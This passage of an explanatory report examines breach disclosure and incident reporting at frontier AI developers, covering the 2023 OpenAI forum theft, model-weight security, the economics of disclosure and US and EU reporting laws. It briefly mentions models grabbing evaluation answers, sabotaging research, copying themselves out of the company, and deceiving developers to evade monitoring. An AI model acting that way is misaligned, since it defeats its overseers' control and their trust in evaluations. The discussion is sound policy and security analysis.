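# Breach disclosure and incident reporting at technology companies, and what they show about an AI developer's security

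## What counts as a breach, and what an AI developer can lose

Breach disclosure means telling the public that someone has gained access to a company's systems or data without permission. Incident reporting means telling an authority. Both practices developed mainly around personal data, such as names, card numbers and medical records. A company that builds advanced AI also holds many other things that outsiders might want, and losing them can hurt people who never dealt with the company.

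In early 2023, an intruder got into an online forum for OpenAI employees and copied discussions of the company's technology. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that executives told the staff and the board but not the public, because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. The public learned of the breach from the New York Times in July 2024.

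The theft at OpenAI raises three questions about disclosure. The first is what companies should disclose: whether OpenAI should have told the public about a theft that touched no customer's data, and if so, how soon and in how much detail. The second is whether companies should also disclose near misses, as this would have been if a safeguard had stopped the intruder at the last step. The third is what a record of breaches proves, including what an outsider could have concluded about OpenAI's security from the story once it came out, or from the fifteen months of silence before it.

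### Incidents, breaches and near misses

A security incident is any event that harms or threatens the confidentiality (who can read them), integrity (whether anyone has tampered with them) or availability (whether they work) of a company's systems or data. A flood of junk traffic that knocks a shop's website offline is a security incident, even though nobody got in. A breach is an incident in which a person or an AI system gains unauthorised access, as when a thief logs in with an employee's stolen password and copies files.

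A near miss gets past at least one safeguard but fails, or ends by luck, before it causes a loss. For example, an employee types a password into a fake login page, but the thief who receives it cannot supply the second code from the employee's phone. A fraudulent email that a filter blocks is not a near miss, because it got past no safeguard. A company that counted such emails would record thousands of near misses.

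A vulnerability is a flaw that somebody could exploit, whether or not anybody has. Fortune (2024) described a vulnerability in an OpenAI app that left users' conversations unencrypted until the company patched it.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) arranges similar ideas as a sequence. A hazard is a condition in a system, and it becomes a situation when it is exposed to the outside world. An incident may follow, which is either a near miss (it could have done harm) or a harm event (it did). The scheme covers harms that AI systems cause and deliberately leaves out attacks on the systems themselves. The last step fits theft badly, because a thief may keep a stolen model for years without using it, and if harm is the test, nobody can say in the meantime whether the theft was a near miss. It is simpler to call the theft a breach from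 the moment of access, whatever the thief does next.

The European Union's AI Act and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, both define AI incidents by harm that has already happened, which leaves out near misses, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists the boundary between incidents and near misses as an unsolved problem.

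People also mix up the words for telling others about an incident. Disclosure means telling the public, for instance in a blog post. Notification means telling the people or organisations affected, as when a hotel chain writes to guests whose card numbers it lost. Reporting means telling an authority, such as a bank's regulator, or a confidential body through which companies share news of incidents. A company can do any of these without the others. OpenAI's staff meeting in 2023 was at most a notification, to the employees whose posts the intruder had read. The company did not inform the FBI, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*.

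A disclosure policy states in advance which incidents a company will reveal, to whom, when and in what detail. Many technology companies publish a similarly named vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how outside researchers can report flaws they find. That policy does not commit the company to disclosing its own breaches.

### What an AI developer holds

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Besides personal data, it holds model weights, source code, training methods, unreleased models, internal discussions, credentials, evaluation environments and customers' prompts.

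Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, explains why they are attractive to steal. Producing them takes enormous computing power, data and research, and RAND cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4. Using them takes only a large enough computer and knowledge of the model's structure, which a thief may be able to work out from the weights. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent for roughly 750 words. Rival companies, criminals and governments all have reasons to want them. Theft can harm everyone else because the developer loses control over how the model is used. A developer that serves a model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut off a user, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy, and no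 one can take the copy back. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

Distillation is a slower way to get much of the same thing. A copier collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a committee of the US Congress that this transfers the model's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the result if the copier releases it openly. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members lose money to distillation, so the warning is not disinterested, but the mechanism is real. It is debatable whether distillation is a breach, because the copier may be a registered customer who is allowed to log in but breaks the terms of service by training another model on the answers.

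Training methods are harder to guard than weights because they are not kept in one place. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that they are found in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and that some of the most valuable could be explained in a short conversation. They are valuable because better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief one working model immediately, a stolen method is useful only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to train models, but it improves every model they train from then on. Stolen methods are therefore mainly useful to rival developers and states.

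Outsiders have less reason for alarm when a developer loses methods than when it loses weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some methods could lower the barriers to dangerous abilities, but that people disagree sharply over whether the spread of general-purpose methods is good or bad for society.

Source code and internal discussions also reveal the developer's methods. An attacker who has the code can search it for vulnerabilities at leisure, then exploit them against the company or anyone who runs its software. A spy can use the discussions to learn what each employee knows and who might be open to an approach. The material taken from OpenAI in 2023 came from internal discussions. It could have been office chatter or an explanation of an important technique, and a statement that "no customer data" was taken does not establish which.

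Unreleased models are the asset that outsiders know least about. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds that developers keep for their own use: versions without the usual safeguards, versions trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour, and versions with fewer restrictions on hacking tasks. A thief who took one of these would not have to remove any protections before using it. The theft could harm the same people as the theft of a released model's weights, but nobody outside the developer would know the model existed until someone used it.

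Credentials, meaning passwords and digital keys, are valuable because they give access to other systems. Every kind of attacker wants them, and the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that even amateurs can exploit credentials that a company has left exposed. If a developer holds keys to its customers' email or code so that an AI agent can work there, an attacker who steals those keys can break into the customers' systems too.

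An evaluation environment is the set of computers, tasks and grading programs a developer uses to test what a model can do, including whether it can do dangerous things. A competitor might want the answers to the tests to post a better score, and a model under test might also try to get them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda that drew on more than 20 specialists, lists the study of AI systems that attack their own host computers among the ten most cost-effective things the field could do. If the answers leak, a good result is no longer reliable evidence about the model, and many of the people who then rely on the model being safe will never have heard of the test.

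Customers' prompts interest blackmailers, business rivals and intelligence services. They also contain a lot of information about other people, such as a doctor's patient, a lawyer's opponent or a colleague a manager dislikes.

All these examples involve copying, but an intruder can also change things and take nothing. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of security rules for AI developers, lists the inputs to a model among the assets that need the strongest protection, because an attacker who tampers with training data can plant a hidden fault. Everyone who later used the model would then be exposed, even though the company had lost no data.

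### Who the attackers are

The usual way to sort attackers comes from RAND's 2024 report, which grouped them by the resources behind a single operation. RAND developed the groups from interviews with 32 experts, including AI company staff and people who work on national security for the government.

| Level | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some training, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
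| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual hackers; groups making a modest effort |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies; also insiders, who have less money but more access |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies and state-backed groups |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

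The levels rank an operation by its method, not by the country behind it. Gekker and colleagues mention a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. That theft is a level 3 attack because an insider with a staff badge carried it out, regardless of who stood to gain.

Nothing has replaced these categories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them unchanged in their July 2026 report, which extends the framework from weights to training methods. The report also lengthens the list of attack routes from 38 to 44, with new entries that include shoulder surfing and former employees. The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues plans for attackers at level 5. It also adds an attacker that is not in RAND's five levels, an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself outside the company. The draft classes this as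 an insider threat but contains no measures specific to it.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers today at roughly level 3 in the table, which would mean that they can probably stop a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee but not a determined state. This is one commentator's estimate, made from outside the companies, and it is hard for an outsider to do much better because public evidence is probably scarcest for the strongest attackers. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. They could not share their evidence, so their testimony suggests that public records undercount these attacks but doesn't provide a figure for how many are missing.

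### Why outsiders depend on disclosure

Customers, insurers, investors and most officials cannot test the security of a developer's data centres themselves, though they could in principle send an auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments rest on public information and public products. When a developer does open its private records, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it has a large say in the timing, the scope and what the assessor may publish. The paper proposes four levels of assurance for audits and places the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible.

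Gekker and colleagues reach a similar view through a different argument. They say there are plenty of written standards for AI security, but regulators lack practical ways to check whether a company follows them. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells such checks, and they disclose this conflict of interest in the paper. Their complaint carries more weight because Brundage and colleagues describe much the same gap, although they too are arguing for more audits.

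Developers may not know much about one another either. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have a private channel for news of threats and vulnerabilities, which Meserole described to Congress. But Gekker and colleagues write that when one organisation discovers a failure or attack, the others often do not learn of it until it happens to them.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A full account of a company's defences would help the next attacker, and RAND accepted that developers hold information they cannot responsibly share. But it leaves outsiders relying on the developer's own statements. A statement about a breach is in one respect better evidence than a general assurance that security is strong, because a breach is a specific event that other people know about. A false statement can be exposed when stolen files turn up, prosecutors bring charges or employees talk. OpenAI's 2023 breach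 became public because anonymous sources went to a newspaper, and the company then had to explain why it had kept quiet.

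## Theory: what a disclosed breach, or silence, tells an outsider

A breach normally reaches the public record when an attacker gets in, the company notices, and the company then tells the public. Over any period, that gives a simple formula:

disclosed breaches = breaches that happen × detection rate × disclosure rate

A company's detection rate is the share of its breaches that it notices. Its disclosure rate is the share of those noticed breaches that it makes public. A company that suffers ten breaches, notices five and discloses two has a detection rate of 50%, a disclosure rate of 40% and a public record of two breaches. OpenAI noticed the 2023 theft from its forum but did not disclose it.

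An outsider who sees only the number of disclosed breaches cannot work out how many a company suffered or what share it disclosed. A company that disclosed two breaches may have suffered only those two, or it may have suffered forty, noticed ten and disclosed two. Epidemiologists and engineers have the same problem with their own counts. In the usual model, which *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) describes, events happen at an average rate λ, each is recorded with probability p, and the average number recorded is λ × p. The same average can therefore come from many events that are rarely recorded or from a few that nearly always are. More years of data give a more precise estimate of the product but do not separate λ from p.

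Even the true number of breaches is an imperfect measure of security, since it also depends on how many attackers try. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk*, warn that simple statistical comparisons of security and harm give spurious results. This could happen, for example, if the companies with the most to steal spend the most on security and also attract the best attackers.

### A worked example

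Suppose a developer with strong security suffers one breach a year and a developer with weak security suffers four (both numbers are invented). The developer with strong security is also better at noticing breaches and more willing to disclose them.

| | Strong developer | Weak developer |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches a year | 1 | 4 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 30% |
| Disclosure rate | 90% | 20% |
| Expected disclosures a year | 0.72 | 0.24 |

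The strong developer has a quarter of the breaches but three times the disclosures.

Suppose an outsider thinks one of these developers is equally likely to be the strong one or the weak one, then sees it go a year without disclosing a breach. The simplest assumption is that breaches happen independently at a steady average rate, so the yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution. The probability of a year with no disclosures is then e^(−m), where m is the expected number of disclosures. That is 0.49 for the strong developer and 0.79 for the weak one. Among 100 developers of each kind, about 49 strong ones and 79 weak ones would have a silent year, so 79 of the 128 silent developers would be weak. The outsider should raise the probability that the developer is weak from 50% to 62%.

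Suppose instead that a law obliges both developers to disclose 90% of the breaches they notice. Nothing changes for the strong developer. The weak one now expects 4 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.08 disclosures a year, and its chance of a silent year falls to 0.34. About 49 strong developers and 34 weak ones would be silent, so a silent year now lowers the probability that a developer is weak to 41%.

The reversal occurs because silence suggests whichever type of developer would normally disclose less. The weak developer notices 1.2 breaches a year (30% of four) and the strong one notices 0.8 (80% of one). When each chooses what to disclose, the weak developer discloses only 0.24 breaches a year and the strong one 0.72, so silence mostly indicates secrecy. The law makes both disclose the same share of the breaches they notice. The weak developer then discloses more because it notices more, and silence becomes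 a good sign.

What a disclosed breach tells an outsider also depends on whether disclosure is voluntary or required by law. If it is voluntary and the outsider sees exactly one disclosure in the year, the probability that the developer is weak falls to 35%, because a strong developer is more likely to disclose a breach. If the law requires disclosure, the probability is 51%, which barely changes the outsider's estimate, since one disclosure is about what either developer would produce. It would then take three disclosures in a year to raise the probability to 70%.

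These results depend heavily on the weak developer's detection rate. If the law stays in place but the weak developer detects only 10% of its breaches, its expected number of disclosures is 0.36 a year, and a silent year raises the probability that a developer is weak to 59%. At a detection rate of 20%, both developers have the same expected number of disclosures, and silence is not evidence either way. So to interpret silence, even an outsider who knows that both companies obey the law needs to know whether the weak one detects 10% or 30% of its breaches.

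A longer silence makes the outsider more confident, but it doesn't make the assumed disclosure rates more accurate. After five silent years, the probability of "weak" is 92% if developers choose whether to disclose and 14% if a disclosure law applies. An outsider who assumed the wrong rates could be very confident in the wrong answer.

The Poisson assumption also makes silence look more informative than it is. Real breaches cluster, for example when one stolen password opens several systems, so even a badly defended company can have quiet years. Some breaches also come out late. BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* describes large ones taking up to 18 months to surface, so a company that disclosed no breach last year may still have had one.

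### Why silence might count as an admission

The developers in the example have fixed habits, but real companies decide whether to disclose, and outsiders can consider why a company would stay silent. Two papers from 1981 concluded that, under certain conditions, this reasoning leads to full disclosure.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who knows the quality of a product and cannot lie about it, because buyers can check any statement afterwards at no cost. Disclosure is free, and the seller may be vague or say nothing. Grossman's example is a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer assumes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said so. If the seller says that there are at least six, the buyer assumes exactly six. The seller therefore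 gains nothing by being vague and gives the full number. This holds even for a monopolist who will never see the buyer again.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can withhold any of them but cannot misstate them. The buyer does best to adopt what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism" and treat anything withheld as unfavourable. In response, the salesman does best to disclose everything relevant to the purchase.

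Economists use the term unravelling for a process in which each round of disclosure gives others a reason to disclose. Smith's Stanford slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will assume that a silent student averages 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by revealing. Once they do, the average of the silent students falls to 2.45, so more of them reveal, and this continues until only the very worst have nothing to gain.

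If this argument held for breaches, a company that had a year without breaches would announce it, and a company with one minor breach would disclose it so that nobody suspected something worse. Outsiders could then assume the worst about any company that said nothing, and no disclosure law would be needed beyond the ordinary ban on fraud.

The unravelling argument fails for breaches mainly because a company cannot prove that it had none. A buyer can count apples to check a seller's claim, but a company that barely looked for breaches can truthfully say it found none. The company with the best record therefore cannot separate itself from the rest, so unravelling cannot start. Milgrom acknowledged that the model assumes buyers can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." An auditor could in principle check that statement for an AI developer, but Brundage and colleagues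 judged that audits strong enough to rule out serious deception are not yet feasible.

Limited attention can also keep outsiders from treating silence as a warning. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer has time to consider only a few of the salesman's facts, and the salesman picks the most favourable ones. A developer that publishes its security certificates but says nothing about breaches is doing much the same, and a busy customer may not notice the omission.

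Finally, disclosure usually has drawbacks, such as the risk of lawsuits or of helping the next attacker. When it does, people whose news is only a little better than the worst keep quiet. In Smith's grades example, a drawback equivalent to losing 0.1 of a grade point would be enough to keep everyone below 2.2 quiet.

Milgrom also gave an example in which a period without failure is good news about a system whose failure rate is unknown. This holds when everyone can see the failures. People could easily misapply it to breaches, because outsiders see only the ones that are disclosed.

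### When outsiders do not know what a company knows

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. Later writers took up the explanation that outsiders do not know whether the manager has any information. In the version that Smith teaches, there is some probability that the manager has no information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. Managers disclose good news but stay silent about bad news, because outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or none.

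In the grades example, suppose that half the students have not received their grades yet and cannot prove it. An employer who meets a silent student has to allow for both possibilities. In equilibrium, students with grades below 2.83 stay silent, and the employer values a silent student at 2.83. That is still below the average student's 3.0, but 41% of the students who have a grade now hide it. Even a small amount of doubt is enough to stop the unravelling. If only one student in ten is waiting for a grade, those with grades below 2.48 still hide them, which is 24% of the students with grades.

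Breaches fit Dye's model well, and in one respect silence gives a company better cover than it does in the model. Dye's uninformed managers are average, so their presence can raise outsiders' opinion of silence only as far as the average. A company with no breach to disclose may be better than average because its defences held, or it may have suffered a breach and missed it. Outsiders can't tell either from a company that is hiding something. During OpenAI's fifteen months of silence, outsiders thought no worse of it, because none of them knew there was anything to ask about.

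A company can no longer pass off its silence as ignorance once outsiders learn from somebody else that it knew. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) describes one way they can find out. If investors hear bad news from another source and the managers then release details showing that things are better than people feared, the managers must have been withholding those details. By the same logic, a company that answers a newspaper story within hours, with an exact account of what the thief did and did not take, has probably known about the breach for some time.

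Smith notes that managers volunteer bad news more often than these models can explain. They may want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out later. Theory is mixed, however, on whether heavier penalties for hiding bad news lead to more disclosure. Dye (2017) found in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* that higher damages, or a higher chance of getting caught, can make a seller disclose less often.

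Suppose an asset is worth 60 on the seller's private information but sells for 80 if the seller keeps quiet. An investigator has an even chance of finding out, in which case the seller pays the buyer damages of 20. The expected penalty is 10 and the gain from silence is 20, so the seller keeps quiet. In an earlier draft of the paper (2015), Dye showed that damages in proportion to the overpayment change this choice only if the expected damages exceed the overpayment. Buyers also know that they may collect damages, so they will pay more to a silent seller, and the higher price leads more sellers to keep quiet. A fine paid to the state instead of the buyers would not raise the price, and a large enough fine would deter silence.

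Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, reached a different result by modeling the threat of lawsuits. In their model, the threat makes managers release bad news early, so investors treat silence as a good sign and managers with moderately good news stop announcing it. Like the outsider in the worked example once the law is in force, these investors can worry less about silence because they have reason to think bad news would have come out.

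### Reporting to an authority, with audits and penalties

*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models a law that makes companies report breaches to an authority, which then warns other companies about what it has learned. Two identical companies each decide how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches they notice. A breach at one can spread to the other. Reporting requires paperwork and hurts a company's reputation if the authority publishes the news. To enforce the law, the authority audits some of the companies that reported nothing, always finds any breach that occurred, and fines the company for it.

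A company that reports pays the reporting cost, C. A company that conceals pays nothing unless the auditors come, and then it pays C plus the fine, F. If the chance of an audit is a, concealment costs a × (C + F) on average. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

a ≥ C / (C + F)

Without audits, no fine, however large, will make a company report. If the fine equals the reporting cost, the authority has to audit half of the companies that stay silent. Laube and Böhme calculated that this would mean more than 40,000 audits in Germany, which had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees. If the fine were nine times the reporting cost, auditing one in ten silent companies would be enough.

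A higher fine for unreported breaches would also punish companies that never noticed theirs, because auditors in the model cannot tell whether a company hid a breach or missed it. In terms of the formula at the start, comparing the number of reports with the true number of breaches found by the audit gives detection and honesty multiplied together, but not either one separately. Real auditors could do better by reading internal messages and asking staff what they knew, which the model leaves out.

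Laube and Böhme concluded that a law requiring companies to report breaches to an authority reduces the companies' total costs only if breaches spread easily between them, reporting costs little, companies detect most of their breaches, and the authority turns reports into useful warnings. They had no evidence that authorities do this last part, and called such laws questionable without it. Their model also leaves out harm to anyone other than the companies, which is a serious gap when a breach could expose an AI developer's model weights.

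Other assumptions favor the law. In the model, auditors never miss a breach, which is unlikely if the intruder works for a capable state. Companies notice 80% of their breaches in the main calculations, a figure the paper describes as optimistic. But the problem of numbers would be much smaller for frontier developers, which are so few that an authority could audit every one each year if it could find good enough auditors.

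The detection rate is also fixed in the model. In a companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), Laube and Böhme let companies choose how much to spend on detecting breaches. Companies under a reporting duty then tend to spend too much on detection and too little on prevention, although some kinds of enforcement may shift spending back towards prevention. The worked example assumed that the law changed only the disclosure rates. If the law also led the weak developer to detect 50% of its breaches instead of 30%, a silent year would lower the probability of "weak" to 25% rather than 41%.

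Reports to an authority help outsiders judge a company only if the authority publishes something, but a company that expects publication has more to lose by reporting. The authority then needs more audits or larger fines to get the same reports.

### The missing rates

None of these models contains a measured detection or disclosure rate for any AI developer. They show how an outsider should reason once those rates are known, and the worked example shows how misleading a wrong guess about them can be.

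Statisticians can estimate such rates when they have some extra information. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018), which studies tuberculosis in Brazil, explains that incomplete counts can be checked against a set of complete ones. For a developer, a complete count would require an outside team to search old logs for every intrusion, including those the company missed. Even then, the count would include only intrusions that left traces.

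Another approach uses incidents that more than one source reports. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) applies it to problems reported by residents. The first report establishes that a problem exists, and the number of further reports shows how readily people report. Similarly, when a breach comes to light through a prosecution, a newspaper or the sale of stolen files, an outsider can check whether the company had already disclosed it. After enough cases, the share already disclosed would suggest how much the company normally reveals. The OpenAI theft is one such case, but one is far too few to give a rate. The sample would also be skewed towards breaches where the thieves were careless or employees talked, and would miss most spying by states.

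Disclosure figures from other industries are a poor substitute for data on AI developers. Sangari, Dallal and Whitman (2022) say in *Modeling Under-Reporting in Cyber Incidents* that companies never disclose a large share of incidents, especially those that involve no legally protected data. Model weights and training methods are not personal data, so the disclosure rate for their theft could be lower than any rate in the usual breach statistics.

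## Legal texts: which incidents must be reported

A disclosure law makes a company's silence easier to interpret only for the incidents the law covers. The laws that apply to AI developers cover the loss of customers' personal data thoroughly but the theft of model weights poorly. In the United States, a developer can have its best model stolen without having to tell any AI regulator.

### Personal data

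California passed the first American breach notification law in 2002. It requires companies to tell state residents when someone has obtained certain unencrypted data about them, such as a name together with a Social Security number. All 50 states now have such a law, according to the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Some also require the company to notify a regulator. The laws differ in their details, and no general federal law replaces them, although federal rules cover industries such as healthcare and finance.

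The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader, because it protects any information about an identifiable person. A company must report a breach to a privacy regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the company must notify them too.

These laws exist so that people can protect themselves, for instance by cancelling a card or changing a password. Source code and model weights belong to the company and usually identify nobody, so their theft does not trigger the laws. A developer would have to notify every customer whose bank details were stolen, but it would not have to notify anyone if its most capable model were stolen, even though that theft could endanger far more people. The laws likewise did not require OpenAI to report the 2023 theft from its staff forum.

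The one possible exception is that a European regulator might treat the theft of a model's weights as a breach of personal data. A model can memorise names and other details from its training text, and a thief might be able to extract them. The report would then be about the people in that text, who are not the main reason to worry about a stolen model.

### Harm to investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The rule applies whether or not the incident involves personal data. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. Merken and Scarcella described the rule as in force in September 2026.

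OpenAI was a private company in 2023, so the rule did not apply to the theft from its forum. Anthropic became subject to the rule when it went public in November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). Google's parent company, Alphabet, already was. Of the rules discussed here, only this one could force a listed developer to tell the public about stolen weights.

Whether a company must report the theft of a model depends more on its finances than on the danger to others. Anthropic's business is its models, so the theft of its best one would probably be material. Alphabet also earns money from search advertising, and its lawyers might conclude that the theft of an equally dangerous model would hardly affect its results. The four days to report start when the company decides that the incident is material, which can be well after it notices the intruder. An attack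 that took nothing would rarely qualify, because it seldom changes what a company is worth.

US law also limits what a company can say about its security. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can take legal action against a company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. A developer that falsely denied a theft would therefore take a legal risk, but this does not mean it has a general duty to announce one.

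### Critical safety incidents in California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, was the first state law to require frontier developers to report incidents involving their models. It applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, which a database of AI laws reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

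1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

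A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

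The condition at the end of the first item leaves a gap in the reporting of stolen weights. Suppose a criminal gang copies a developer's best model in March and uses it in October to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The theft becomes reportable only in October, and only if someone can establish that the gang used the stolen copy. The report would then mostly explain a death the authorities already knew about, and they would have lost seven months in which they could have looked for the thieves or warned hospitals.

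None of the other three items covers this kind of theft. The second and third also require harm, and the fourth covers only deception by a model. The weights might be worth more than $1 billion, and the law counts intangible property, but copying the file does not make the model do any of the three listed things. A model that copied itself out of the company might be different, since it would have evaded its developer's control.

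SB 53 also has a faster deadline for emergencies. If a developer discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. On a plain reading, this duty does not cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, even if the thief is dangerous, because such a theft is not yet a critical safety incident.

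The first version of New York's law, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), would have required developers to report the theft, accidental release or escape of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, even if no injury had occurred. Developers would also have had to report the critical failure of a technical or administrative control, which would have included some near misses. An event was reportable only if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which the bill set at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages.

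Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature change it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she proposed replacing the text almost word for word with California's, and that legislators then won back a few stricter terms. They did not win back the wider definition of an incident, and the final text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's four kinds. Illinois adopted the same definition in Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026.

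New York did keep a shorter deadline. A developer in California has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, while New York will allow 72 hours from January 1, 2027. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or, if earlier, when it knows enough to form a reasonable belief that one has, according to New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). A company therefore cannot gain time by delaying its determination. Illinois will also allow 72 hours from a reasonable belief, starting on the same day, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. New York and Illinois also have the 24-hour rule for emergencies.

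Faster reports help officials respond to an attack, but neither state has changed the list of events that trigger the reporting deadline, so they don't help with stolen weights.

All three states ask for a short report that gives the date, the reason the event qualifies, a brief description in plain language, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. California and New York exempt the reports from their public records laws. Officials will publish anonymised, combined summaries once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Outsiders may learn from the summaries how many incidents a state reviewed, but not which developers had them, so the summaries will add almost nothing to any one company's track record.

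Fines for failing to report go up to $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In California and New York, the fines apply only to large frontier developers, which are those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller companies that train frontier models have the same duty to report but do not face the same fines. New York has started preparing to enforce its law. According to National Law Review, the reporting portal is already open, and the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026.

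SB 53 may also affect disclosure through the safety frameworks that it requires large developers to publish. A framework must explain, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased weights and responds to critical safety incidents. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, point out that the commitments in a framework are legally binding. If a developer promised in its framework to disclose any theft of weights, California could fine it for breaking that promise. However, the law does not require the promise, so a developer can leave it out to avoid the risk of a fine.

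### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, which supervises those models.

Sidhu and colleagues quote the Act's full definition of a serious incident, which covers four kinds of harm: death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, a provider has two days to report disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 for the rest. The definition does not mention theft. A lawyer could argue that stealing valuable weights is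 serious harm to property, but a developer could answer that it still has its own copy.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to comply with Article 55. Kodama and Chen list its reporting deadlines as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. The five-day deadline applies to stolen weights even if nobody has been hurt, a case that the California, New York and Illinois laws leave out.

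Developers must also give the AI Office much more detail than an American state would receive. They must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days afterwards. The reports must explain the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures the developer has taken or recommends.

The Code's weakness is that signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter, and Meta has not. A company that does not sign must show the European Commission that it meets the Act's requirements in some other way, but it could argue that the Act does not treat a theft as a serious incident until harm follows. Kodama and Chen wrote that the Commission would begin enforcement in August 2026. The reports go to officials, so even a full account of a theft need not reach customers or the public.

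The main rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Public or confidential | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach laws | Breach of certain personal data | People affected; sometimes a regulator | Varies by state | Notice to individuals | No |
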